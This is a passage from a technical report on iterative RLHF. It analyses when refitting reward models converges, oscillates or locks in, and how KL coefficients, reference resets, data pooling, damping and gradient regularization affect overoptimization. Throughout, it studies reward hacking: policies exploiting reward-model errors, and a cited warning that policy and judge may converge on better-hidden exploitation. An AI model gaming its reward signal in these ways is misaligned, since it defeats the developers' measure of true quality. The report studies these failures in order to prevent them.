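so splitting the same distance into k rounds adds b × d × ln k.

In the invented example with a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, a single round to 20 nats gains 0.9 standard deviations of the gold score. Four rounds ending at the same 20 nats would gain 2.1. The gold score would then peak at four times the distance, which is 16 times the KL divergence, or about 320 nats.

The formula can't hold for every k, because the gain at a fixed distance would grow without limit as the developer refitted more often. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the distance per round becomes too small, and they left testing both assumptions to later work. They also point out that refitting does not reduce the losses already reflected in a, such as losses from random noise in the reward model.

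### Four rounds with a fixed gold model

Wolf and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on repeated refitting. They used instructions from AlpacaFarm, a 410-million-parameter policy, proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million parameters, and a gold model with 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the current policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose between them. The researchers then trained a new proxy from the same base model and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran each configuration with eight random seeds, except one that had four.

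The KL coefficient was 0.0001, so L is only bounded by 5,000. The guarantee would require kappa to be below 0.0002, so in practice there was no guarantee. For normal rewards with a standard deviation of 1, the exact optimum would be 50 million nats from the reference. The penalty therefore hardly restrained the policy, and how far the policy moved depended mostly on how long it was trained.

Wolf and colleagues note that the convergence theorem does not cover their loop, because small changes in the reward model can change the optimal policy a great deal. The penalty does limit how strongly the exact optimal policy reacts to such changes, but with a constant of 5,000, the limit is too loose to be useful.

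They varied three parts of each round:

| Part of the round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | All rounds pooled, equal samples from each round, or the latest round only | Pooling worked best, mainly between 50 and 200 nats |
| Reward model | The latest, the average or minimum score of all so far, or averaged weights | Little difference at 70 million parameters |
| Starting policy | The supervised model, a mix of earlier weights, or the last policy | The supervised model was the most robust start |

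With pooled data and a restart from the supervised model, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed from round to round. The gold score at a given divergence also rose, but the gains faded after about three rounds. Some overoptimization remained after the fourth round in every configuration.

The clearest improvement was at large divergences. In the first round, gold scores collapsed and became negative beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the supervised model kept positive gold scores at those divergences, however the researchers combined the data. Part of the remaining problem was not visible in average scores. After rescaling proxy and gold rewards to the same mean and variance, Wolf and colleagues found that the two distributions still moved apart at high divergence in every round.

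Policies that continued from the last round did much worse. They overoptimized again in the second round, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Restarting from the supervised model with the same data sampling method gave better results every round. Wolf and colleagues attribute the continued policies' failure to falling entropy, which left their responses too similar after prolonged training for further optimization to help. Starting from a mix of the previous round's initial and final weights gave steady improvement on average, but the seeds that had overoptimized most did not recover.

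The extrapolation by Gao and colleagues assumes that distances add up, which describes a policy that continues from the last round. Their formula also gives a negative gain for a round that goes too far past its own peak, so the failure is consistent with the formula. But it casts doubt on the assumption that a and b stay constant, because a policy that has lost most of its variety is a worse starting point than the original model.

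All these configurations had the same KL coefficient and hence the same bound on L, yet some improved steadily and others collapsed, so the bound can't explain which worked. A direct test would vary beta while measuring kappa, and Wolf and colleagues did neither in these comparisons.

### Why pooling and restarts may help

Pooling comparisons across rounds makes the reward model less sensitive to the latest policy. If each round adds the same number of comparisons, the newest make up a quarter of the data in the fourth round. A change in the latest policy then shifts the training data a quarter as much as it would without pooling, which should lower kappa by a similar factor.

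In the two-answer loop with c = 1 and beta = 0.4, when labelers tire of common answers, refitting on only the latest data makes the policy oscillate indefinitely. With pooled data, a policy that starts at 75% moves to 22%, 52% and then 50%, where it stays. But at beta = 0.0001, the policy would keep switching almost completely between the answers for more than a thousand rounds.

Pooling data across rounds slows lock-in but doesn't prevent it. If labelers come to prefer common answers and each refit uses only the latest data, A's share rises from 51% to 85.5% within about 30 rounds. With pooled data, its share is still only about 53.5% after 100 rounds, but it continues to rise. The changes between rounds are so small that a developer could easily mistake this drift for convergence.

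*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves that pooling also slows convergence when language models train repeatedly on a mix of real and generated text. When half of the text in each round is real, the remaining error halves every round if the developer discards older data, but shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds if the developer keeps everything.

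In the AlpacaFarm experiments, most of the benefit of pooling seems to have come from having more comparisons rather than from the lower sensitivity. By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. Drawing equal samples from all rounds also reduces the weight of the latest policy but keeps the total fixed, and it did only slightly better than using the latest round alone. This fits the finding by Gao and colleagues that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

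By the fourth round, with the larger reward models, averaging the scores of all models so far or taking the lowest score did nearly as well as pooling. Both methods also limit how much one refit can change the reward. If the policy maximizes the average of four models' scores, replacing one model moves the average by a quarter of the difference between the old and new models' scores.

Restarts leave L unchanged, but they keep drift from accumulating across rounds and give every policy the variety of the supervised model. They also bring the loop closer to the assumptions of the basic theory. But the developer discards any useful progress from earlier rounds.

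### What a plateau can show

Gains that fade after three rounds could mean that the loop is converging, that the reward model is too small to improve further, or that the policy keeps changing without getting better. The third case can occur in the two-answer loop at beta = 0.4. If the gold model rates both answers equally, the gold score stays constant even though 71% of the policy's probability moves from one answer to the other every round.

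Wolf and colleagues tracked gold scores, reward distributions and KL divergence from the reference, all of which could stay constant while the policy alternates. Four rounds would also be too few to establish convergence, even with a direct comparison of consecutive policies. At a contraction factor of 0.9, two loops with different starting points could still be as much as 66% of their initial distance apart after four rounds.

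The fixed gold model also removes one source of feedback, which is that human judges can change their standards in response to what they read. Its preference between two given responses never changes, so the policy can influence the refit only by changing which responses appear in the data. Hardt proves that such a change has no effect on a predictor that can fit any pattern and has unlimited data, provided that the same cases remain possible. Kappa would therefore be zero for a reward model that could reproduce the gold model's preferences exactly. In these experiments, any feedback came from the limited size of the reward model and its training data.

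### Measured oscillation

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, simulated 3,000 rounds, enough to distinguish oscillation from convergence. They studied identity preference optimization (IPO), a method without a separate reward model. The reward of a response is the probability that people prefer it to a response from a sampling distribution, and the policy maximizes this reward minus a KL penalty. If the current policy supplies the sampled responses, a new policy changes all the rewards, which has the same effect as a refit. (Their paper uses the inverse of the KL coefficient, converted here.)

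The main example has three responses with circular preferences, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each response beats one of the others with probability 1/2 + a. The even split is a stable point at any beta. With a fixed, even reference and all comparisons drawn from the current policy, the theorem guarantees convergence when beta is above 0.87a. Applying the bound on total variation to the spread of the changes in reward lowers this limit to 0.75a. The even split becomes unstable only when beta is below 0.58a.

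If people choose the winning response 80% of the time, a is 0.3. As beta is lowered, the tighter guarantee ends at 0.23 and instability begins at 0.17. Between these values, a policy that starts near an even split returns to it, but the theorems do not cover policies that start further away.

Two choices other than beta also affect stability. If half of the sampled responses come from a fixed source, all of these thresholds halve. Moving the reference toward the current policy raises them. If each round's reference is a log-scale mix with 90% of the weight on the current policy, instability begins at 1.32a instead of 0.58a. If the reference is always the current policy, the loop oscillates at every beta.

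Chen and colleagues then used human ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset with several responses per prompt. For each pair of responses, they picked one rated quality at random and converted the difference in scores into a preference probability. This produced 118 sets of four responses with circular preferences and 4,924 with a consistent order. On the circular sets, oscillation became stronger on average as beta fell or as the reference followed the policy more closely, but its strength varied widely. On the consistent sets, the same changes concentrated the policy on the top response until it had almost no variety.

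These results are the best evidence in this report that a weak penalty can make a preference loop oscillate, but the random choice of qualities may have created many of the circular preferences. The simulations also compute each optimal policy exactly, without the errors and shared parameters of a trained network.

### Refits that reinforce errors

Repeated refitting can also drift steadily in the wrong direction. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) argue that when a policy exploits errors in the reward model, it fills the next training set with exploitative responses, and refitting on these can reinforce the errors. Standard training does not account for the policy's effect on the next reward model because it treats the current one as fixed. They derive a correction to the reward that includes how each response would change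 the next reward model.

The first test used a small neural network as the reward model and a known true reward. Over 4,000 rounds, the standard policy moved toward the best answer and then drifted away from it, while the corrected policy reached it. The drift was more likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward. Increasing the reward model's capacity could greatly improve the standard loop. This fits the theory, since a more flexible reward model should have a lower kappa.

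The language model experiment ran for 500 rounds. In each round, a policy with 1 billion parameters wrote eight responses to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score. The exact correction takes too much computation at this scale, so the experiment used two approximations. One uses the simulated judge to estimate how far the reward model overrates a response, and the resulting policy won 63% of decided comparisons with the standard policy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions. The other estimates the error from the last two versions of the reward model, and its policy won 55%, with 374 ties.

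The comparison covers only the final policies, so it shows that the corrections helped but not that the standard loop collapsed. The experiment also updated only the last layer of the reward model, which limited its capacity to correct errors.

The simplest estimate from two versions adds a multiple of the latest change in a response's reward. This assumes that a falling reward means the response was overrated, which holds only if the judge is fixed. In the two-answer loop, a falling reward may instead mean that labelers have tired of an answer. Adding the full latest change would then triple the beta needed to prevent oscillation, from 0.5 to 1.5 at c = 1.

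### Updating the reward model during training

Some newer methods update the reward model during a run rather than once per deployment. *Cooper* (2025) tested this on math problems. With a fixed reward model, accuracy on MATH500 fell from 58% to below 52% after about 120 steps, while the training reward jumped to nearly its maximum. With a reward model that was updated alongside the policy, training remained stable and accuracy reached 58.05%. The run with the fixed reward model had also reached 58% before the collapse, so updating mainly prevented a loss that early stopping might also have avoided.

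*Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (2025) describes a similar pattern in a system that writes its own search questions, answers them and judges the answers. When the researchers stopped training the judge, the system improved at first and then began to exploit the judge. Training the judge again greatly reduced the problem.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) alternates between updating the policy and updating the reward model. Each iteration starts from the original base models, much like the restarts that worked best on AlpacaFarm, and uses earlier models only to produce better training data. Both models continued to improve in the second round, but two rounds are too few to show whether the process settles.

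These three studies measure performance, but none reports whether successive policies get closer together. Good scores could also mislead if the policy and its judge develop the same faults. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that the two may converge on an equilibrium in which the exploitation is only better hidden. That equilibrium would still meet every definition of stability used here.

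### Judges whose standards shift

Hardt's analysis covers the case that a fixed gold model leaves out, in which the labels themselves respond to the deployed model. Suppose the average label for a response is a stable part, such as its quality, plus f times the score that the deployed model gives it. With squared loss and a penalty of weight w on large scores, each refit gives

new score = (stable part + f × old score) / (1 + w)

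The scores converge from every start exactly when the absolute value of f is below 1 + w. With f = 2 and no penalty (w = 0), they diverge. With f still at 2 and w = 3, each round halves the distance to a stable point where every score is half the stable part, so the scores rank quality correctly but on the wrong scale.

A developer could therefore stabilize such a loop by adjusting the reward model instead of the policy. The tradeoff is similar, because dividing all scores by 4 has the same effect on the policy as quadrupling beta.

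Hardt also shows how to estimate the feedback from two refits. In this model, each change in the scores is f/(1 + w) times the previous one. If a score rises by 0.4 in one refit and falls by 0.3 in the next, the ratio is −0.75, so the scores oscillate but settle. A developer could apply this check to a real loop, although noise in the reward models would make the ratio uncertain.

The check fails if standards also change for reasons unrelated to the model, because the ratio then mixes feedback with outside drift. If the loop is a contraction, the effect of its starting point still fades, but the loop may not settle. For example, if standards move in a regular cycle, the scores eventually cycle too. Raising beta would make the policy react less to each change, but it would not stop the judges' standards from changing.

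## Ways to gain reward without lowering the coefficient

A developer can gain reward without lowering beta, or stabilize the refitting loop without raising it. They can keep beta fixed and move the reference policy, change how training approaches a high reward, or make each refit react less to the latest policy.

### Reference resets

A reference reset restarts the KL penalty from the current policy. Suppose the reward model stays the same and every round trains to the exact optimum. The first round multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/beta), apart from a normalizing constant, and every later round multiplies it by the same factor again. After i rounds the policy is

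π_i(y) = π_ref(y) × e^(i × r(y)/beta) / Z

which is also the optimal policy for a single run with the coefficient beta/i. Resets can therefore hide a large move. With normally distributed rewards, a standard deviation of 1 and beta = 0.3, each round ends 5.6 nats from its own reference. After five rounds the policy is 139 nats from the original one, exactly as far as a single run at beta = 0.06 would take it.

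If the developer refits the reward model before every round, the exponent becomes the sum of all the rounds' rewards divided by beta. A change of up to delta in only the latest reward model still shifts the policy by at most delta/(2 × beta) in total variation. If the same change is present in all i reward models, the bound is i times as large. At beta = 0.3 and delta = 0.05, the bound is 0.08 for one round and 0.42 for five. Resets therefore protect against a single bad refit, but not against an error that every reward model shares, such as a bias toward long answers. Errors that are independent across refits have an effect between these two cases, because their sum grows only with the square root of i.

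### Same ideal policy, different results

In theory, then, resets at a fixed beta achieve nothing that a lower beta could not. The experiments in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gave a different result. The task was to summarize Reddit posts, and a gold reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the preferences and judged the summaries. The table shows how often it preferred the policy's summary to the reference summary:

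| Model | Before training | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets | DPO, fixed reference | DPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% | 45.9% | 45.5% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% | 68.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% | 71.6% | 73.4% |

For the smaller Pythia model, resets beat every fixed coefficient the researchers tried. They also beat the beta/i schedule described earlier, although the ideal policy in each round is the same for both. A run with resets at beta = 0.3 and a run without them at beta = 0.06 had similar proxy rewards at step 1,200, as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward.

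The two methods must therefore reach different policies, which is possible because training only approximates the optimum. The form of the penalty may also contribute. The researchers added the KL estimate to the loss. With some estimators, this penalizes the forward KL divergence, and the equivalence then fails even in theory.

The advantage of resets did not extend to every task. On AlpacaFarm, resets came within half a percentage point of an ordinary KL penalty for models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but fell 3.6 points short at 3 billion. Resets also need long rounds. The summarization results improved with more steps per round, and the researchers settled on 200 because 400 took too much computation.

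### Flat optima

The paper's explanation is that long rounds lead the policy to flat optima, where small changes in the network's weights hardly affect the reward. In the Pythia runs, the gradient norm, which measures how steeply reward changes with the weights, jumped after each reset while the reward climbed. Once the reward leveled off, three things fell: the gradient norm, the sharpness of the optimum (the largest drop in reward under 32 random changes to the weights), and the reward model's prediction error on the policy's own outputs. The next round therefore began with a reward model that was more accurate on the responses it had to score.

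According to the supporting theory, training that keeps the gradient small favors flat optima, where the policy seldom produces two similar responses with very different proxy rewards. The proxy must be wrong about any such pair if the true reward changes only gradually between similar responses. Suppose that true rewards differ by at most 1 between similar responses, and that a tenth of the policy's response pairs are similar but differ by more than 3 in proxy reward. The proxy's Bradley–Terry loss then exceeds that of the true reward by at least 2 × (0.95 − 0.73)² × 0.1, or about 0.01. This is small compared with the loss of 0.69 from guessing, so the bound shows that sharp optima involve some proxy error, but not that they explain most overoptimization.

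The proof also assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, whereas language models generate discrete tokens. It requires a measure of how similar two responses are. In mathematics, the true reward may not vary gradually, because one changed digit can make an answer wrong.

### Penalizing the gradient directly

If the benefit comes from flatness, a developer can aim for it without resets. Gradient regularization subtracts a multiple of the squared gradient norm from the objective. To estimate the effect of this penalty, the training code computes the gradient on a batch, moves the weights a tiny distance along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses, and compares the two. In one set of runs, this raised the policy update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is negligible next to the 7.4 seconds spent generating responses.

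With gradient regularization and no KL penalty, the 3-billion-parameter model won 59.2% of its comparisons on AlpacaFarm. That was 6.4 percentage points more than with a KL penalty and 15 more than with neither. For the smaller models, gradient regularization beat the KL penalty by less than 2 percentage points. The researchers repeated the pipeline three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and gradient regularization beat the KL penalty each time, although resets did best with the most accurate reward model. On grade-school math with a language model as judge, the larger model reached 67.8% with gradient regularization, about 12 percentage points more than with a KL penalty.

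The size of the advantage at 3 billion parameters is uncertain because the search at that size covered only two KL coefficients and one strength of gradient regularization. On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano provided both the training preferences and the final evaluations, so the win rates would not reveal errors in its judgment. The paper acknowledges that a reward model may also have flat regions where it is wrong. Gradient regularization could then steer the policy toward those regions, and a low gradient norm would wrongly suggest that the reward was reliable there.

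Gradient regularization also does not bound sensitivity as the KL penalty does. Suppose a policy can freely set the log odds of two answers, A and B, and A's reward is higher by g. The gradient of the average reward is p × (1 − p) × g, where p is A's probability. As p approaches 1, the average reward approaches its maximum and the gradient approaches zero, so the best policy always gives A, however small g is. If a refit makes B's reward higher, the best policy switches to always giving B. Gradient regularization changes which policy a real network reaches, but without a KL term, L is as unbounded as in unpenalized training. None of these runs refitted the reward model, so they don't show how the method would behave in a refitting loop.

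### Resets without a reward model

Researchers have also tried resets in direct preference optimization and related methods, where the reference appears in the loss. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues call this the trust-region approach in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2025). A hard update copies the policy into the reference after a set number of steps, while a soft update mixes a fraction of the policy's weights into the reference at every step.

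DPO's loss depends on how much more the policy favors the chosen response than the reference does. As this margin grows, the loss flattens out, as the Bradley–Terry loss does when the gap between two scores is large. DPO often lowers the probability of both the chosen and the rejected response, which moves probability to responses nobody has rated. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that the flat loss makes this hard to reverse. Resetting the reference to the current policy returns the margin to zero and restores the curvature.

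For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, the best trust-region updates raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a public benchmark, from 18.2% to 27.7% for DPO and from 14.4% to 29.5% for IPO. The win rate for KTO, which scores single responses instead of pairs, rose only from 14.2% to 16.5%. At equal KL divergence from the original model, the trust-region policies also scored higher on qualities such as helpfulness and coherence.

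Resetting too often hurt performance. A 2.8-billion-parameter summarization model trained with a reset every 512 steps won 47% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 42%. With a reset every 64 steps, it won 30% and lost 60%. This fits the beta/i formula, because more resets at the same beta let the policy move further, and past some point the extra distance lowers true reward.

In the table above, the DPO columns show almost no benefit from resets on the same kind of task. The gradient regularization paper suggests this may be because DPO has no separate reward model whose sharp peaks a policy could exploit. That does not explain why Gorbatovski and colleagues found gains, so the effect of resets on DPO probably depends on the model and on how well each group tuned the settings.

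### Settling before each reset

In a refitting loop, the order of refits and resets matters. If the developer resets the reference at every refit, no fixed reference constrains the policy, and with circular preferences the loop oscillates at every beta, as simulations by Chen and colleagues showed. The developer can instead refit with the reference fixed until the loop settles, and then reset it. Cui and Koeppl use this order for games with many agents and call it prior descent.

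The convergence guarantee then holds between every two resets, because the bound 1/(2 × beta) is the same for any reference. In the two-answer loop with labelers who tire of common answers, suppose the refitted lead of A is 0.5 − m, where m is A's share minus B's. At beta = 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.5, the loop settles with A at 61%. One reset raises A's settled share to 67%, a second raises it to 70%, and further resets bring it toward 75%, where labelers like both answers equally. With a fixed reference, lowering beta raises A's share to only 63% before the loop stops settling, at a beta of about 0.47.

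Prior descent loses this advantage when labelers come to prefer whatever is common. At beta = 0.6 and a fixed, even reference, such a loop returns to an even split. But if the reference gives A 51% of the time, the loop settles at 56%, and the next two resets take it to 73% and 92%, so the sequence locks in even though every stage converges.

Cui and Koeppl ran 100 iterations between resets in their epidemic game and multiplied beta by a constant after each reset. They reasoned that a better prior is harder to improve on, so the policy should stay closer to it. With a constant beta, the method found exact equilibria in two simple games but did not converge within 1,000 iterations in the epidemic game.

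A rising coefficient also limits the total response to a persistent error. If each reset multiplies beta by 1.25, successive rounds add r/beta, 0.8r/beta, 0.64r/beta and so on to the exponent. The total approaches 5r/beta, so with a fixed reward, no number of resets can take the policy past the optimum for beta/5 or raise the total sensitivity above 5/(2 × beta). The drawback of prior descent is its double loop. Cui and Koeppl did not combine it with deep reinforcement learning because of the computation required, and in RLHF every stage would require several rounds of new labels.

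### Making refits less reactive

A developer can meet the condition kappa/(2 × beta) < 1 by lowering kappa instead of raising beta. Collecting more comparisons from the latest policy does little to lower kappa. It reduces the noise in each refit and slowly raises the divergence the data can support, but kappa measures how far the best fit itself moves when the policy changes.

Comparisons that don't depend on the latest policy do lower it, which is also why pooling data from earlier rounds helps. But the reward model must then also fit responses that the policy no longer produces, which may make it fit current responses less well.

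A stronger penalty on the reward model's weights also lowers kappa, but it usually shrinks the rewards as well, and shrinking both by the same factor has the same effect as raising beta. The penalty helps only when it shrinks the reaction to the policy more than it shrinks the rewards. With a squared loss and a penalty of lambda/2 times the squared length of the weights, the fitted weight on an independent feature with variance v shrinks to v/(v + lambda) of its unpenalized value. At lambda = 0.1, a feature with variance 1 keeps 91% of its weight and one with variance 0.05 keeps 33%. The developer therefore gains stability with little loss of reward if real differences in quality show up in features that vary a lot and the feedback from the policy acts through features that vary little.

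### Partial updates

Damping leaves both beta and the reward model's fit alone and limits how much of each update takes effect. Suppose the developer moves only a fraction w of the way from the old policy to the new optimum, for example by answering that share of requests with the new policy and the rest with the old one. In the two-answer loop with labelers who tire of common answers, the next difference in shares is

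m' = (1 − w) × m − w × tanh(c × m/(2 × beta))

and its slope at the even split is

1 − w − w × c/(2 × beta)

The loop settles if this slope is above −1, which requires w to be less than 2/(1 + c/(2 × beta)). A small enough w therefore restores convergence at any positive beta. With c = 1 and beta = 0.05, a full update swings the policy almost completely from one answer to the other. At w = 0.09, a policy that starts at 75% moves to 68%, 62%, 57%, 52% and then 50%.

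Damping doesn't change the stable point, so the developer keeps whatever reward the low beta makes available there. Averaging the old and new reward models' scores with weights 1 − w and w gives the same slope. However, damping makes the policy slower to settle. At the coefficient of 0.0001 used by Wolf and colleagues, w would have to stay below 0.0004 for c = 1, and the policy would need thousands of rounds.

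When labelers favor what is common, the slope becomes

1 + w × (c/(2 × beta) − 1)

which is greater than 1 for every positive w once beta is below c/2. At beta = 0.4, a small lean toward A grows by 25% per round with full updates and by 2.5% with w = 0.1. Damping then only delays lock-in and makes it harder to notice.

Damping does help in a third case, circular preferences. Near the even split of a rock-paper-scissors loop, a full update rotates the policy's deviation from that split by 90 degrees and multiplies its size by a factor q. A damped update, which gives the full update weight w, multiplies the squared size by (1 − w)² + w² × q², so the deviation shrinks if w is less than 2/(1 + q²). If people pick the winning response 80% of the time and beta is 0.05, q is about 3.5 and w must be below 0.15.

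The distinction between opposing and self-reinforcing feedback also appears in performative prediction. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, studied models that take one gradient step per round instead of refitting fully. In their counterexample the outcome rises with the model's parameter, and each step multiplies the distance to the stable point by

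1 + step size × (sensitivity × smoothness − strong convexity)

Beyond the usual threshold, the bracketed expression is positive, so the distance grows for every step size. Reversing the sign of the feedback makes both terms in the expression negative, so the updates converge at any sensitivity if the step size is small enough.

Taking many steps between deployments can work better than taking small steps and deploying after each one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found this in a credit-scoring simulation far outside the range the guarantees cover, where taking many steps came much closer to the stable point and needed far fewer deployments.

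### Stability without a sensitivity condition

All these methods depend in some way on how strongly the data react to the model. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove a form of stability that holds however strongly the data react. Their result uses regret, a quantity from online learning that equals the total loss of a sequence of models minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. An algorithm has no regret if this difference, divided by the number of rounds, goes to zero whatever data arrive.

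Their theorem concerns a mixture, in which the developer picks one of the run's T models at random each time one is needed. The mixture is stable if no single model would have predicted the resulting data better on average. The mixture's excess loss is at most the regret divided by T. The proof is short because no-regret algorithms already work against an adversary who chooses each round's data after seeing the model, and a population that reacts to the model is no harder to handle. The remaining error is sampling noise, which averages to zero.

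Refitting on all the data so far is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex. Farina and Perdomo illustrate this with a model that predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. Refitting on only the latest outcome makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1. Refitting on all outcomes, starting from a prediction of 0, gives 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and so on, approaching 0.5. No single prediction is stable, not even 0.5, because it makes the outcome 1. The mixture of these predictions is nearly stable, because half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1, and 0.5 is the best fixed prediction for them.

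In RLHF, a developer who pools comparisons can therefore obtain a stable mixture of reward models at any beta, including zero, if the reward is linear in known features and the loss has a penalty on the weights. A version of the theorem also covers data that depend on every model deployed so far, so it still holds when labelers' tastes carry over from round to round.

This guarantee is much weaker than convergence to one reward model. The developer has to keep every reward model and choose at random which of the policies trained on them to serve. The theorem doesn't imply that the last reward model is stable or that successive policies become more alike. It also relies on convexity, which neural reward models lack. The bound on the excess loss shrinks slowly. With the linear reward and feature lengths used earlier, it is 8/lambda × (ln T + 1)/T. After 15 rounds at lambda = 1, the bound is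 2.0, almost three times the loss from guessing.

A companion paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), gives an algorithm whose number of rounds, or deployments, grows roughly as d × ln(1/e), where d is the number of parameters and e is the allowed excess loss. Earlier methods needed a number polynomial in 1/e. Farina and Perdomo also prove that, for high accuracy, no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The improvement is large for small models, but a neural reward model has millions or billions of parameters.

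The same paper shows that if sensitivity × smoothness / strong convexity is at most 1, averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture its algorithm finds gives a single stable model. The number of deployments needed doesn't grow as this ratio approaches 1, whereas ordinary refitting becomes very slow. If the ratio exceeds 1 by a fixed margin, finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard, so computer scientists believe no efficient algorithm can do it in general. Randomizing over models therefore removes the minimum beta for stability on average, but a minimum is still needed to guarantee that one stable reward model can be found efficiently.

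Neither kind of stability implies a high reward. Farina and Perdomo point to earlier examples in which the stable model has the highest possible loss after deployment. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim directly for the policy that performs best once the environment has reacted to it. Their algorithm deploys slightly altered policies, measures the reward each one earns, and uses the differences to choose the next step. It provably reaches the optimum, but only if the weight on an entropy bonus is large enough relative to the environment's reaction. If the transitions between states react too strongly, no weight satisfies this condition. The algorithm also counts the entropy bonus in what it maximizes, so a larger weight again reduces the reward somewhat.
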